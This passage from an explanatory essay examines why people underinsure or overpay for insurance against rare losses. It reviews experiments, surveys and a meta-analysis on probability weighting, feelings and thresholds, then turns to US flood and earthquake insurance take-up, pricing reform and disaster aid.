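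An experiment could separate these explanations by asking each group how likely a payout is. If the people offered terrorism cover gave higher probabilities, and this accounted for their willingness to pay more, the cause would be their beliefs about the risk. Researchers could also tell everyone the probabilities, such as 1 in a million for terrorism and 4 in a million for any cause. Naming a cause should then no longer change how likely people think a payout is, so if they would still pay more for terrorism cover, that would be evidence that a feeling directly affects the price.

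The original result has other limits. The groups were small, and no one paid real money. In McClelland and colleagues' auctions, hypothetical bids at low probabilities were about twice the real ones. Each person also priced only one policy. Someone who saw both would probably notice that the broader policy already covers terrorism, so the result does not show that anyone would choose the terrorism policy over the broader one at the same price.

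Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) report in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that 93% of American homeowners' policies in 1995 were broad policies, which covered every cause of damage that the contract didn't exclude. They argue that people will pay considerably more to be certain they are covered against nearly everything than to be covered against a list of named causes. This seems to conflict with the flight and hospital results, but mortgage lenders also wanted broad policies, so homeowners might not have chosen them on their own.

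### Life insurance for a single flight

Travellers have also bought narrow cover with their own money. In the 1960s, passengers could buy life insurance for a flight from an airport vending machine for a couple of dollars, according to The Autopian's *Decades ago people were so scared to fly on planes*. Eisner and Strotz's *Flight Insurance and the Theory of Choice* (1961) treated flight insurance as a problem for economic theory.

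Buying life insurance that covers only a flight is puzzling. A family that loses its main earner needs roughly the same amount of money whether the cause is a plane crash or a heart attack, and ordinary life insurance covers both. Under expected-utility theory, a traveller should prefer ordinary life insurance unless flight insurance costs less per dollar of expected payout.

According to the feelings account, passengers about to board a plane fear a crash because it is easy to picture and could happen soon. Loewenstein and his co-authors argue that the time left before an outcome affects how strongly people feel about it. A heart attack at some unknown date is less frightening, even if it is far more likely.

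Yet a life insurance policy doesn't make the plane any safer, so a passenger who is afraid of dying has the same reason to be afraid after buying one. Fear could still lead to a purchase if the passenger is worried about the family's finances, or if frightened people take whatever protection is on offer. Sales figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Some purchases may also have had ordinary causes. A machine is convenient, and a traveller without life insurance may have wanted temporary cover without applying for a full policy. Other travellers may have overestimated the chance of a crash.

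### Electric shocks and lost money

In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested whether people respond less to probability when an outcome stirs stronger feelings. As Sunstein describes the study, participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, or one that might cost them $20, and said what they would pay to avoid taking part.

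| Outcome to avoid | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20. When the chance was 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. If avoiding a 99% chance of the shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, so the median price of $7 was about 70 times too high. The median price to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money was only five times the expected loss.

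If these answers reflect how people really choose, no single curve of decision weights can describe their choices. The curve must be much flatter for frightening outcomes, which would explain why a formula fitted to gambles over money is little help in predicting what people will pay to avoid a painful death.

But the shock also differs from the $20 in having no price, so participants can't multiply it by 1% as they can the money. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people respond less to probability when an outcome isn't a sum of money, because they can't easily combine such an outcome with its probability. On this view, an outcome without a price could produce much the same pattern even if it weren't frightening.

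In another experiment from the 2001 paper, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they could have either for certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments in laboratories around the world, did not reproduce this effect. This experiment tested hope rather than fear, so the failure doesn't directly refute the shock result, but it weakens the general claim that strong feelings make people insensitive to probability.

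### Paying to remove a cancer risk

People distinguish poorly between small probabilities even when they have no particular reason to be upset. Sunstein cites a survey in which people would pay only 15% more to cut their risk of dying while travelling by 7 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is 75% larger. Supporters of the feelings account therefore have to show that frightening descriptions make this insensitivity worse.

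Sunstein tried to do so with about 100 law students at the University of Chicago, whom he divided at random into four groups. Each group said what it would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. For two of the groups, he described the cancer as "very gruesome and intensely painful". A draft of his article gives these results:

| Risk removed | Plain description, median (mean) | Gruesome description, median (mean) |
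|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $25 ($71) | $100 ($133) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 ($194) | $100 ($241) |

A tenfold increase in the risk quadrupled the median offer when the description was plain but left it unchanged when the description was gruesome. The difference between the two descriptions was smaller for the average offers, which rose to about 2.7 times their original level with the plain description and 1.8 times with the gruesome one.

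The gruesome description raised the students' average offer by 87% for the smaller risk and 24% for the larger one. Paying more to avoid a more painful cancer can be sensible, but if the students had offered more only for that reason, their offers should have risen by about the same proportion at both probabilities. This difference is what one would expect if the image had made probability matter less.

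The students' answer form may have produced some of this pattern. It offered seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more". A student who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-a-million risk should pay roughly $1,000 to remove one ten times larger, but the form recorded every sum from $800 up as the same answer. This limit would have lowered the average most in the group with the highest offers, which faced the larger risk and read the gruesome description. The two equal medians are also weak evidence that probability made no difference, because each group had about 25 students and the gaps between the amounts were large.

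### Beliefs about terrorism after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave Americans vivid images of a kind of disaster that few had considered before. For *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) surveyed 94 Harvard Law School students in spring 2002. Half estimated how many people foreign terrorists would kill in attacks on planes in the next 12 months. The others estimated deaths from all attacks by foreign terrorists, including those with bombs and bullets.

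Viscusi and Zeckhauser excluded four people whose answers included figures above a million. Among the rest, the median estimate was 75.5 deaths for attacks on planes and 100 for all attacks, and the averages were 189 and 404. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that people gave much the same answer whether they considered one type of attack or all of them. This supports Fox's view that the belief itself can depend on the description. However, the answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a real difference. Belief could explain the flight-insurance result only if people gave higher estimates for the narrower category, and in this survey neither the median nor the average was higher for attacks on planes.

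The median student thought there was a 1-in-20 chance that attacks on planes would kill at least 4,000 people. But the median best estimate was close to the bottom of the students' range. If the worst case dominated their decisions, it did so even though they thought it was unlikely.

Students' answers about airport security suggest that worry may have influenced what they would pay. The median student would pay $20 more for a plane ticket to halve the risk of an attack, and $50 more to eliminate it. Eliminating the risk should be worth about twice as much as halving it, but the median offer was 2.5 times as much.

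Most of those asked about cutting the risk to 1 in 10 million per flight would have paid about as much as for halving it, with a median of $27.50. The median for complete safety was $22.50 higher, which implies that removing the last 1-in-10-million risk is worth $225 million per attack prevented on one's own flight. This estimate is rough, because a gap between medians doesn't show how much more any one person would pay. Still, the amount is hard to justify by the risk of death alone. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that people might reasonably pay extra to be free of anxiety, which is possible only if the risk disappears. Prospect theory also predicts a premium for eliminating a risk, so this result does not establish that worry caused the premium.

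Other people have given much higher estimates of their own danger. Phillips and Pohl, in *Terrorism, Lightning and Falling Furniture*, describe a survey of 100 people working in central London before the 2005 bombings. On average, respondents put the chance that a terrorist attack would directly threaten them or their families at 34%. The chance that terrorists would kill a given person in the United Kingdom in 2017 was about 1 in 2 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because being threatened is much more common than being killed and the question included relatives. But anyone who believes they face a 34% chance of serious harm has a good reason to pay for protection, even if they take probability into account.

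Phillips and Pohl nevertheless argue that dread shapes people's perception of terrorism more than their estimates of the odds do. They also note that the standard model of perceived risk, which includes dread among more than 20 factors, explains only about 20% of the variation in how risky people consider things to be.

### Why some people worry and others don't

The feelings account could explain both peaks in the auction bids if some students pictured losing their money and others did not. Unlike salience theory, it allows people who face the same sums to react differently. Researchers have found that people who form vivid mental images have stronger bodily reactions to what they imagine. Worry was associated with high bids in the experiment by Schade and colleagues, and with lower thresholds among the Dutch homeowners.

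Such links do not show whether worried people pay more because of the feeling itself or because they believe a loss is more likely. In experiments by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in 1995, anxious people tended to choose safer options for themselves, but anxiety made no such difference when they chose for someone else. If they had only believed that bad outcomes were more likely, they should have been cautious for the other person too. This is good evidence that feelings can affect choices directly, although the choices did not involve buying insurance.

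To test this view, researchers also need to measure how vividly people picture a hazard before looking at demand for insurance. Otherwise, they can explain any level of demand by assuming that the images were weak or strong enough to produce it. Loewenstein and his co-authors, for example, suggest that flood insurance sells badly because floods evoke weak images, but a living room full of muddy water is not hard to imagine.

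Attention may be easier to measure. Fox points out that "terrorism" appeared in *New York Times* headlines 19 times in the six months before the 2001 attacks and 246 times in the six months after. Insurers' behaviour also changed sharply. Kunreuther and Pauly report that American insurers had covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at almost no extra charge, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and cost insurers $725 million. The 2001 attacks cost about $40 billion, most of which these insurers paid. Afterwards, they excluded terrorism or charged very high prices to cover it.

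Kunreuther and Pauly explain this mainly by saying that the attacks pushed the risk above a threshold of concern. Vivid images could have contributed, but insurers also had new evidence that a single attack could ruin them, and this would have given them reason to raise their prices even without an emotional reaction.

Strong images don't always lead people to protect themselves. In a 1966 experiment, Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer that varied in how frightening they were. Those who saw the most frightening film smoked less afterwards but were less willing to have an X-ray, perhaps because it might have confirmed what they feared. Some people may likewise go without insurance because picturing a disaster vividly upsets them, so they avoid thinking about it.

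## Whether a low probability by itself lowers demand

The explanations for underinsurance and overpayment differ most clearly in how they predict demand for insurance will change when a loss becomes rarer but larger, with the expected loss and loading unchanged.

Each risk in the table has an expected loss of $1,000. The last three columns show the most that the household with $300,000 would pay for full cover if it had logarithmic utility, if it followed Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, or if it had logarithmic utility but ignored every loss with a probability below 2%.

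| Probability | Loss | Logarithmic utility | 1992 formula | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2,000 | $1,002 | $815 | $1,002 |
| 1 in 10 | $10,000 | $1,015 | $1,336 | $1,015 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $1,214 | $2,555 | $0 |
| 1 in 200 | $200,000 | $1,643 | $3,027 | $0 |

Under expected-utility theory, the household pays more for cover against the rarer loss because that loss would bring it closer to ruin. Overweighting small probabilities makes the increase steeper. Search costs also favor insuring the rarer loss, because finding a fair policy is worth $643 a year to the household for the 1-in-200 loss but only $15 for the 1-in-10 loss. Worry probably also raises demand for cover against the rarer loss, if people fear the size of a loss more than its probability. But under the threshold view, demand collapses once the probability is low enough.

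In their urn game, Slovic and colleagues found that demand for insurance fell as the probability of a loss fell. Theil used the same probabilities with a different description and found that demand rose instead. Neither experiment put participants' own money at risk.

### An experiment with real losses

Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008), in *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses*, suspected that people in earlier experiments had preferred to insure likely losses because of features of the experiments other than the probabilities. The details of their method given here come from their 2009 revision of the paper. Unlike the urn game, their experiment put real money at stake.

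Participants first took a 15-question quiz on current events, American history and geography. They earned $60 if they got at least eight answers right and $30 otherwise. The questions were easy (one asked who invented the light bulb), and all but one person earned $60. The researchers excluded that person from the analysis, so everyone in it had the same amount to lose. Because people had worked briefly for the money, losing it should have felt more like a real loss.

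Each participant then made 18 decisions. For each decision, a sheet showed how many orange and white balls a basket contained, how much the participant would lose if an orange ball was drawn, and the price of full insurance. The largest losses could take everything they had earned. The researchers shuffled the sheets so that people saw the gambles in different orders.

After everyone had finished, the experimenters drew a numbered ball to select the one decision that would count and collected the premium from those who had insured. They then filled a bucket with the right mixture of ping-pong balls and drew one. If it was orange, those who hadn't insured paid for the loss. This way, an unlucky draw couldn't influence later decisions, and nobody could treat the 18 gambles as a portfolio in which the losses average out.

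Laury and colleagues compared gambles with the same expected loss and loading but different probabilities. For example, a 1% chance of losing $60 and a 10% chance of losing $6 both have an expected loss of 60 cents. People bought more insurance against the less likely losses, the reverse of the urn game's result.

Both expected-utility theory and overweighting predict this direction, but the small stakes favour overweighting. For someone with $300,000 and logarithmic utility, risk aversion adds less than a hundredth of a cent to the value of insuring either loss, so they should hardly care which one to insure. A clear preference for insuring the rarer loss therefore needs a stronger cause, such as people giving extra weight to small probabilities or judging the $60 as if it were all they had.

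In the 2008 version, Laury and colleagues concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the cause must be something other than the relative probability of the losses. In the published version, they allowed that low probability may be one cause among several. This softer conclusion is easier to defend because the experiment shows that a low probability doesn't always reduce demand, but can't show that it never does.

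### Objections to the experiment

Nobody in the experiment could lose more than $60 or leave with less money than they had brought. People may insure more readily when a loss only shrinks their winnings. In *Too risky to hedge* (2025), a laboratory study of investment and hedging, participants insured significantly less when they faced losses than when they faced gains. If Laury's participants saw the quiz money as winnings, their choices may overstate how much insurance people buy to protect what they already own.

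Stakes alone don't explain the disagreement, however. Schade and colleagues used large sums and very small probabilities, and many of their participants would pay nothing for insurance. So some people ignore rare losses even when a lot of money is at stake. The study does not show that the same people would have paid to insure against a likelier loss of equal expected value.

The results also depend on the range of probabilities tested. Experimenters who draw real balls from a bucket can show a chance of 1 in 100, but a chance of 1 in 100,000 would take 100,000 balls. People whose threshold for ignoring a risk is well below 1 in 100 would take a 1-in-100 gamble seriously and buy insurance as expected-utility theory or overweighting predicts. Most of the Dutch homeowners Robinson and Botzen surveyed seem to have had thresholds that low, if they had any.

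Defenders of the threshold view can also object, as with the Dutch survey, that the experiment forced people to think about the risk. But accepting this objection changes the threshold view. If a written question is enough to make people take a rare loss seriously, they ignore such losses because they don't think about them until something brings them up, not because they have a firm rule of treating small probabilities as zero.

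### Predicting purchases from risk attitudes

Researchers usually infer people's attitudes to risk from the insurance they buy. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) instead measured those attitudes using choices between lotteries, then tried to predict how much insurance the same people would buy.

The 1,730 participants were students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned money from a task and then risked losing some of it. In each of 12 scenarios, with different probabilities and loadings, they chose what share of the loss to insure, from none to all.

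The lottery results were typical. Most people overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, and the median person weighed losses 2.7 times as heavily as gains. A person one standard deviation above average in probability weighting, loss aversion or the curvature of utility bought about 4% more insurance. Probability weighting mattered more when the loss was unlikely, as prospect theory predicts.

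But these links were too weak to be much use in predicting how much insurance people bought. Jaspersen and colleagues put the measured attitudes into 17 models, including expected utility and several versions of prospect theory, and all 17 predicted less accurately than random guesses. In the model that best ranked people within a scenario, someone predicted to insure 10 percentage points more of the loss than another person actually insured only 0.8 points more.

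The models overstated the effect of price. A simple expected-utility model predicted more than six times the response that people showed. The participants also insured a larger share of a loss when it was more likely, whereas all the models predicted that they would insure at least as large a share when it was unlikely. In the models, at a 10% loading, for example, the household with $300,000 should buy about $72,500 of cover against a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and about $67,600 against a 20% chance of the same loss.

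The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Laury's. According to *Insurance demand experiments* (2022), an article about the same 1,730 people, the possible loss was a fixed amount, so a lower probability meant a smaller expected loss. In Laury's experiment, the loss grew as the probability fell, so the expected loss stayed the same. Both results would follow if people bought more insurance against risks that seemed more serious overall, and judged seriousness more by the size of the loss than by its probability.

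In the literal sense, a low probability by itself did lower demand in the experiment with a fixed loss, even though premiums fell along with the probability. This is a problem for the view that overweighting explains most insurance purchases. It only weakly supports the threshold view, because the result would be the same if demand fell gradually with probability, with no cut-off.

Perhaps lotteries are a poor guide to how people think about insurance. Jaspersen and colleagues checked this by fitting a model of risk aversion and distorted probabilities to some of each person's insurance choices and using it to predict the rest. These predictions were better than those based on lottery choices, but it was more accurate to assume that each person would buy their own average amount every time. People seem to have a fairly stable liking for insurance that these models don't capture.

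### Learning a risk from experience

In all of these experiments, participants could read the probability of a loss. Homeowners often have only their memory of past floods, or of years without one, and people who learn about risks from experience seem to treat rare events differently.

*Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017) describes the experiments that established the description–experience gap, a difference in how people weigh rare outcomes depending on how they learn the odds. Greg Barron and Ido Erev asked people to choose repeatedly between two unknown gambles and showed them the results each time. In 2004, Barron and Erev, with Ralph Hertwig and Elke Weber, let people sample outcomes from two unknown gambles before choosing one to play for money. People gave rare outcomes too little weight in both experiments, whereas Kahneman and Tversky had found that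 people gave them too much weight when the odds were described in words.

Arithmetic explains part of this. The chance that an event with probability p never appears in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and a person makes 20 draws, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A homeowner with a 1% yearly risk of flooding has about a 74% chance of going 30 years without a flood. Most people who rely on experience will therefore underestimate a rare risk, even if they remember everything they have seen.

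Estimating a small risk from a few draws can produce two opposite errors. Of 100 people who each make 20 draws at a probability of 1%, about 82 will see no loss, 16 or 17 will see exactly one, and one or two will see more. If they estimate the risk from what they saw, those who saw no loss will put it at zero, and those who saw one will put it at 5%, five times the true risk. Their average estimate will still be about right. People who act on these estimates could refuse insurance or pay several times the expected loss for it, even if they have no threshold below which they ignore risks and do not distort probabilities.

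This can't explain the split in the chip auctions, where students knew the odds. It also works less well for floods than for burglaries or house fires. A flood hits many neighbours at once, so people in the same street have seen similar samples. They would tend to err together, underinsuring for decades and then perhaps overinsuring after a flood, rather than splitting into two groups in the same year.

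Small samples don't account for the whole gap either. Royal cites a 2008 experiment by Ryan Jessup and co-authors, who described the gambles to people beforehand and then showed them the results of their repeated choices. The descriptions made people more sensitive to rare events at first, but in later rounds they underweighted those events again. Because they already knew the odds, mistaken beliefs are unlikely to explain the change. After a long run of uneventful results, people may give a probability less weight in their choices even if their estimate of it stays the same.

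Some insurance experiments fit this pattern. In 2000, Philip Ganderton and co-authors had people buy insurance as they faced a series of possible disasters, and Royal reports that they insured more against the more likely losses. In a 2011 experiment by Aric Shafran, people took more chances with rare, severe hazards than with common, mild ones that had the same expected outcome. Shafran's comparison is close to Laury's, but the result is the opposite. Royal suggests that the description–experience gap may explain why Laury's and Ganderton's results differ. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their stakes and instructions. A better test would randomly assign people to read the odds or learn them from experience, with the same losses and premiums.

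Outside the laboratory, a 2015 study by Mark Browne and co-authors compared a German company's sales of flood and bicycle-theft insurance. Customers favoured insurance against theft, the more frequent event, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in expected loss. But floods and thefts differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of probability.

### Buying insurance year after year

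Royal ran a longer experiment to see how people learn about a hazard. He gave 156 students in California imaginary properties worth $30 each. A property had either a 5% or a 15% chance of a disaster each year, and the students didn't know which. A disaster was equally likely to destroy half or all of the property's value, so the average loss was $22.50.

In one part, students saw the 19-year history of each of eight properties and decided once whether to insure it. In another, they kept one property for up to 50 years. They could not insure it for the first 19 years, and then decided every year whether to do so. They also estimated the chance of a disaster before each decision. One randomly selected result determined their pay.

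The premium was $2.25, $4.50 or $7.50, depending on the student. The lowest premium equalled the expected loss for someone who knew only that the two levels of risk were equally likely. Take-up was 78% at $2.25, 50% at $4.50 and 46% at $7.50. About four-fifths of the students faced the $7.50 premium.

In the long game, take-up among students with high-risk properties rose from 57% in year 20 to 64% in year 50. Among those with low-risk properties it fell from 44% to 27%, partly because the students with the cheapest insurance stopped playing at year 45. The fall mostly reflected sensible decisions rather than growing neglect of an unlikely loss. A low-risk property had an expected loss of about $1.13 a year, and all the students with one who were still playing in year 50 faced a premium at least four times that.

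Surprisingly, 27% were still paying it. Mistaken beliefs could explain many of these purchases. The median estimates of risk were close to the truth, but the most common answer was 50%, and anyone who believed that would consider even the highest premium a bargain. Royal suggests that some students may have answered 50% to avoid thinking about it, in which case their answers do little to explain why they bought insurance.

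Given the same evidence about the risk, students were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to insure in the long game than in the one-off decisions. Royal attributes the gap mainly to inertia. Students who had insured the year before were about 12 percentage points more likely to insure again, after allowing for what they had learned and for lasting differences between students. When his model included this habit, students appeared equally risk-averse in both settings.

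Inertia could reduce demand for insurance against rare losses in particular. Suppose that people start without insurance, consider buying it only after a disaster and otherwise repeat what they did last year. They would soon have a reason to insure against a common hazard, but may go decades without covering a rare one. A low probability would then reduce demand by making disasters less frequent, even if people didn't misjudge the risk or give it too little weight. The habit would do less harm if people started out insured.

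Royal found no sign that students gave recent disasters more weight than old ones. Buying insurance after a disaster was reasonable in his experiment, because a disaster was evidence that the property was high-risk. Kunreuther and Pauly removed that reason in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* (2015) by telling participants in a web experiment the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would cause, and that neither would change from one period to the next.

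About 63% of participants made choices consistent with expected-utility theory, but Kunreuther and Pauly caution that these people may have been following some other rule. Someone who refuses insurance in every period may find the loading too high or may be ignoring the hurricane risk, and the choices would be the same in either case.

Some of the others were uninsured people who suffered a loss, said they were unhappy about having been uninsured, and then bought cover. They had learned nothing new about the probability, so neither a search for information nor a sensible revision of beliefs explains the purchase. Regret might explain it, although some may have doubted that the risk was really constant. Insured people who had not suffered a loss rarely dropped their cover, which again suggests that people tend to repeat their last decision.

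People bought insurance after a loss, whereas in the $40 auctions run by McClelland and colleagues, the share of high bids fell after the red chip. The students in the auctions seem to have thought that another red chip was less likely, while the uninsured hurricane victims regretted choosing not to insure. A loss that carries no information about the risk can evidently either raise or lower demand for insurance.

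Experiencing simulated disasters can lead people to buy real insurance. Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, had people play ten rounds of a game with simulated weather shocks and insurance, then offered each of them a real weather policy one or three days later. The game raised take-up by 9.1 percentage points from a base of 20%, about as much as a 45% increase in the perceived probability of future disasters would have. Cai and Song attribute most of the increase to the simulated experience itself.

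### Averages across 38 studies

Individual experiments differ so much that a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, might show whether lower probabilities generally reduce demand. Mankaï and colleagues collected 65 estimates of average willingness to pay from their 38 studies, all for losses with a probability of 5% or less. They divided each estimate by the expected loss, so a value of 1 means people would pay exactly the fair premium.

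| Group of estimates | Average willingness to pay ÷ expected loss | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 65 |
| Surveys | 0.64 | 40 |
| Experiments | 1.46 | 25 |
| Laboratory experiments only | 1.78 | 8 |
| China | 0.45 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 1.02 | 12 |
| Germany | 1.59 | 13 |

The regression tables show that this ratio falls as the probability of a loss rises, although the abstract could give the opposite impression. The researchers regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the stated probability and other features of each study. The coefficient on probability was between about −23 and −34 in every version reported. A study of a 1% risk would therefore have a ratio 26% to 40% higher than an otherwise similar study of a 2% risk. Mankaï and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people neglect small stated probabilities, and suggest that those probabilities were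 above most people's thresholds.

However, a higher ratio at lower probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that people exaggerate those probabilities. If the possible loss stays the same, going from a 2% to a 1% risk halves the expected loss. If the ratio then rises by 26% to 40%, willingness to pay falls by only 30% to 37%. People who hardly adjust their offers to the probability would produce this pattern even if they always offered less than the expected loss. Underestimates of the expected loss could also contribute by making the ratio look too high.

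The regression is also fragile. It uses 23 features to explain 65 estimates, and the article is inconsistent about the share of estimates from studies that stated no probability, giving 68% in the text and 32% in the summary table. The negative sign of the coefficient on probability is probably more trustworthy than its exact size.

Willingness to pay was 19% to 25% lower in studies that did not state the probability, which is consistent with the description–experience gap, although only one of the three main estimates was clearly statistically significant. The setting made a much larger difference, with laboratory estimates about four times as high as survey estimates, other things being equal. This supports the objection that experiments like Laury's make people unusually willing to insure. Real money doesn't seem to be the reason, since amounts were not consistently higher or lower in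 studies that gave people an incentive to answer truthfully.

The overall average is 0.87, but Mankaï and colleagues find two peaks in the ratios, with about 71% of them below 1 and 14% above 2. This may be because some people ignore the risk while others overpay. However, each ratio is the average for a group of people, so the peaks could also come from low averages in Chinese surveys and high ones in German experiments, without any split among the people in each study.

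Mankaï and colleagues also repeated the regression without the zero offers and obtained similar results. If low probabilities reduced demand by making more people offer nothing, leaving out those offers should have noticeably changed the estimated effect of probability. So rarer losses do not seem to have produced many more refusals within the range of probabilities they studied. The check is indirect, because it compares different studies instead of the same people at different probabilities.

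## Why so few households buy flood and earthquake cover

Ordinary home insurance in the US excludes floods, so homeowners who want flood cover have to buy it separately, and most don't. The main seller is the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program, which had 4.5 million policies in 2026, down from 5.5 million in 2010, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Flood Insurance* (1 October 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) reports that private insurers had another 643,467 policies in May.

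The federal flood insurance programme maps the areas where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1% (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, 2025). The flood figures below come from GAO, and those for earthquakes and general home insurance come from *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy* (Marcoux and Wagner, 2023).

| Group | Share insured |
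|---|---|
| Properties inside mapped flood zones | 43% |
| Properties outside mapped flood zones | 2% |
| High-risk properties, mapped or not (federal policies only) | 14% |
| California homeowners, against earthquakes | 10% |
| US homeowners, general home insurance | over 95% |

Most homeowners have some insurance, and the gap is in disaster cover that they have to buy separately. In France, home insurance includes natural disasters by law, so a household that insures its home makes no separate decision about floods. *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains* (Tesselaar, Botzen and colleagues, 2023) describes how France, Belgium and Spain share the cost of floods between households at high and low risk. In its projections for 2050, flood cover in these countries costs about €13 a year per household, compared with nearly €400 in Sweden, Ireland and the United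 Kingdom, where premiums reflect the risk to each home. When flood cover comes automatically with home insurance, wide coverage is little evidence of how people weigh an unlikely loss.

Where cover is voluntary, most flood damage can be uninsured. The 2025 floods in the Texas Hill Country caused an estimated $1.1 billion of damage to residential buildings, of which the federal programme expected to pay $135 million, or about 12%. *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* (Araullo, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of households in some of the worst-hit communities had flood insurance. An Associated Press analysis in *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that 2.1% of properties had flood insurance in the parts of eastern Kentucky that flooded in 2022.

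### Turning down insurance at less than the fair premium

Households may have good reason to decline cover if premiums are high enough relative to expected payouts, so low take-up alone does not show that they neglect the risk. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, therefore compared the premiums homeowners paid with the payouts they could expect. The details here come from the pre-publication version (Wagner 2021), which links records of more than 70 million federal policies to houses in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states between 2001 and 2017.

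In high-risk flood zones, the average premium was only about two-thirds of the expected payout. Every risk-averse homeowner should buy insurance at that price, but more than 40% of homeowners in these zones had none.

Wagner also estimated how much homeowners would pay for cover, using reforms that Congress passed in 2012 and 2014. These raised premiums every year for older houses, built before the programme required raised foundations, for reasons unrelated to any change in the homeowners' own risk. Simply comparing people who faced high and low premiums would have given the wrong answer, because premiums and demand both tend to rise after floods. Wagner estimated that a 10% higher premium reduces demand by about 2.5%, and that only about half of high-risk homeowners would pay as much as their expected payout.

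For the household with $300,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000, a premium at two-thirds of the expected loss would be $667, and the insurance should be worth $1,214. The household should refuse only if it believes the chance of a flood is below about 0.55%. So a homeowner who thinks a flood is half as likely as it is could refuse even at this price while giving full weight to the probability they believe. Refusal at a subsidised price means that loading isn't the reason, but it doesn't show that anyone treats the risk as zero.

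The threshold view predicts the weak response to price, but lenders' requirements could also explain it, because homeowners who must hold a policy would keep paying when the price went up.

### Higher premiums since the pricing reform

The subsidies that Wagner measured have since shrunk. The programme now bases premiums on each property's flood risk, under a pricing method called Risk Rating 2.0. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 66% of premiums rose in the first year. Because the law limits increases for a main home to 18% a year, GAO estimated that it could take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach their full price.

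The Associated Press estimates that a typical policy now costs $1,100 a year, about 90% more than five years ago. The number of federal policies fell by about 500,000, or roughly 10%, over the same period. If homeowners responded as Wagner estimated, the price increase would have reduced the number of policies by about 15%, so higher prices could account for the whole decline. Some of the homeowners who dropped federal policies switched to private insurers and still have cover.

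Price explains much less of why take-up was low to begin with. By the same estimate, halving every premium would raise take-up inside the flood zones only from 43% to about 51%. This assumes that people would respond to a large discount as they did to the increases Wagner studied, which is uncertain.

Some homeowners who drop their policies are weighing the price sensibly. Dan Charlson of Lake Charles, Louisiana, told the Associated Press that he gave up his insurance when the premium rose from about $900 to $4,000, because he had flooded only once in 50 years. That suggests a 2% chance of a flood each year. GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* puts the average federal claim paid to homeowners over the past decade at $88,700. If he expected a flood to cost him that much, his expected loss would be about $1,774 a year, and a household with $300,000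 and logarithmic utility should pay up to about $2,100 for cover. It should buy at $900 and refuse at $4,000, as he did. However, one flood in 50 years is a poor guide to the risk, and the new premium suggests that the programme puts his expected loss much higher. He and the programme disagree about the probability of a flood or the damage it would do, but he seems to give the probability plenty of weight.

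Many other premiums are still too low to cover the expected claims, so loading gives these homeowners no reason to refuse cover. GAO estimates that the programme will fall $27 billion short before its premiums cover its costs.

Private insurers can't run at a loss for decades as the federal flood programme does, so they have to charge more for earthquake cover than they expect to pay in claims. Some of the 90% of California homeowners without this cover may be turning down a price that is too high even by the expected-utility benchmark. The low take-up of earthquake cover is therefore weaker evidence that people neglect the risk than Wagner's result for floods.

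### Government aid, lack of cash and other reasons

Homeowners might skip insurance because they expect the government to pay for the damage, which economists call charity hazard. In practice, federal disaster aid averaged $3,500 per homeowner over the past decade, about 4% of the average flood insurance claim. After the 2022 floods in Kentucky, federal aid was nearly $90 million, roughly a fifth of the lowest estimate of rebuilding costs.

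The decision to insure depends on how much aid people expect. Homeowners on average expect aid to cover only 11% of the damage, according to Marcoux and Wagner, although GAO reports that some people expect too much. If the household with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 expected $11,000 in aid, the most it should pay for full cover would fall from $1,214 to about $1,054. It should still buy cover at a fair premium, and certainly at a subsidised one. Marcoux and Wagner calculate that aid explains less than 15% of the gap between what homeowners will pay and what the insurance is worth to them.

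Lack of cash is harder to dismiss. Marcoux and Wagner point out that the average premium was about 1% of the median income in high-risk flood zones, and that many homeowners buy a policy the day after a flood, when they could presumably have afforded it the day before. But an average doesn't show what the poorest households can afford, and premiums have risen sharply since. Most of the people affected by the Kentucky flood lived on less than $30,000 a year, and a $1,100 premium would take at least 3.7% of that income. Poorer households should value insurance more, because a flood would take a larger share of what they own, but they may still be unable to find the money.

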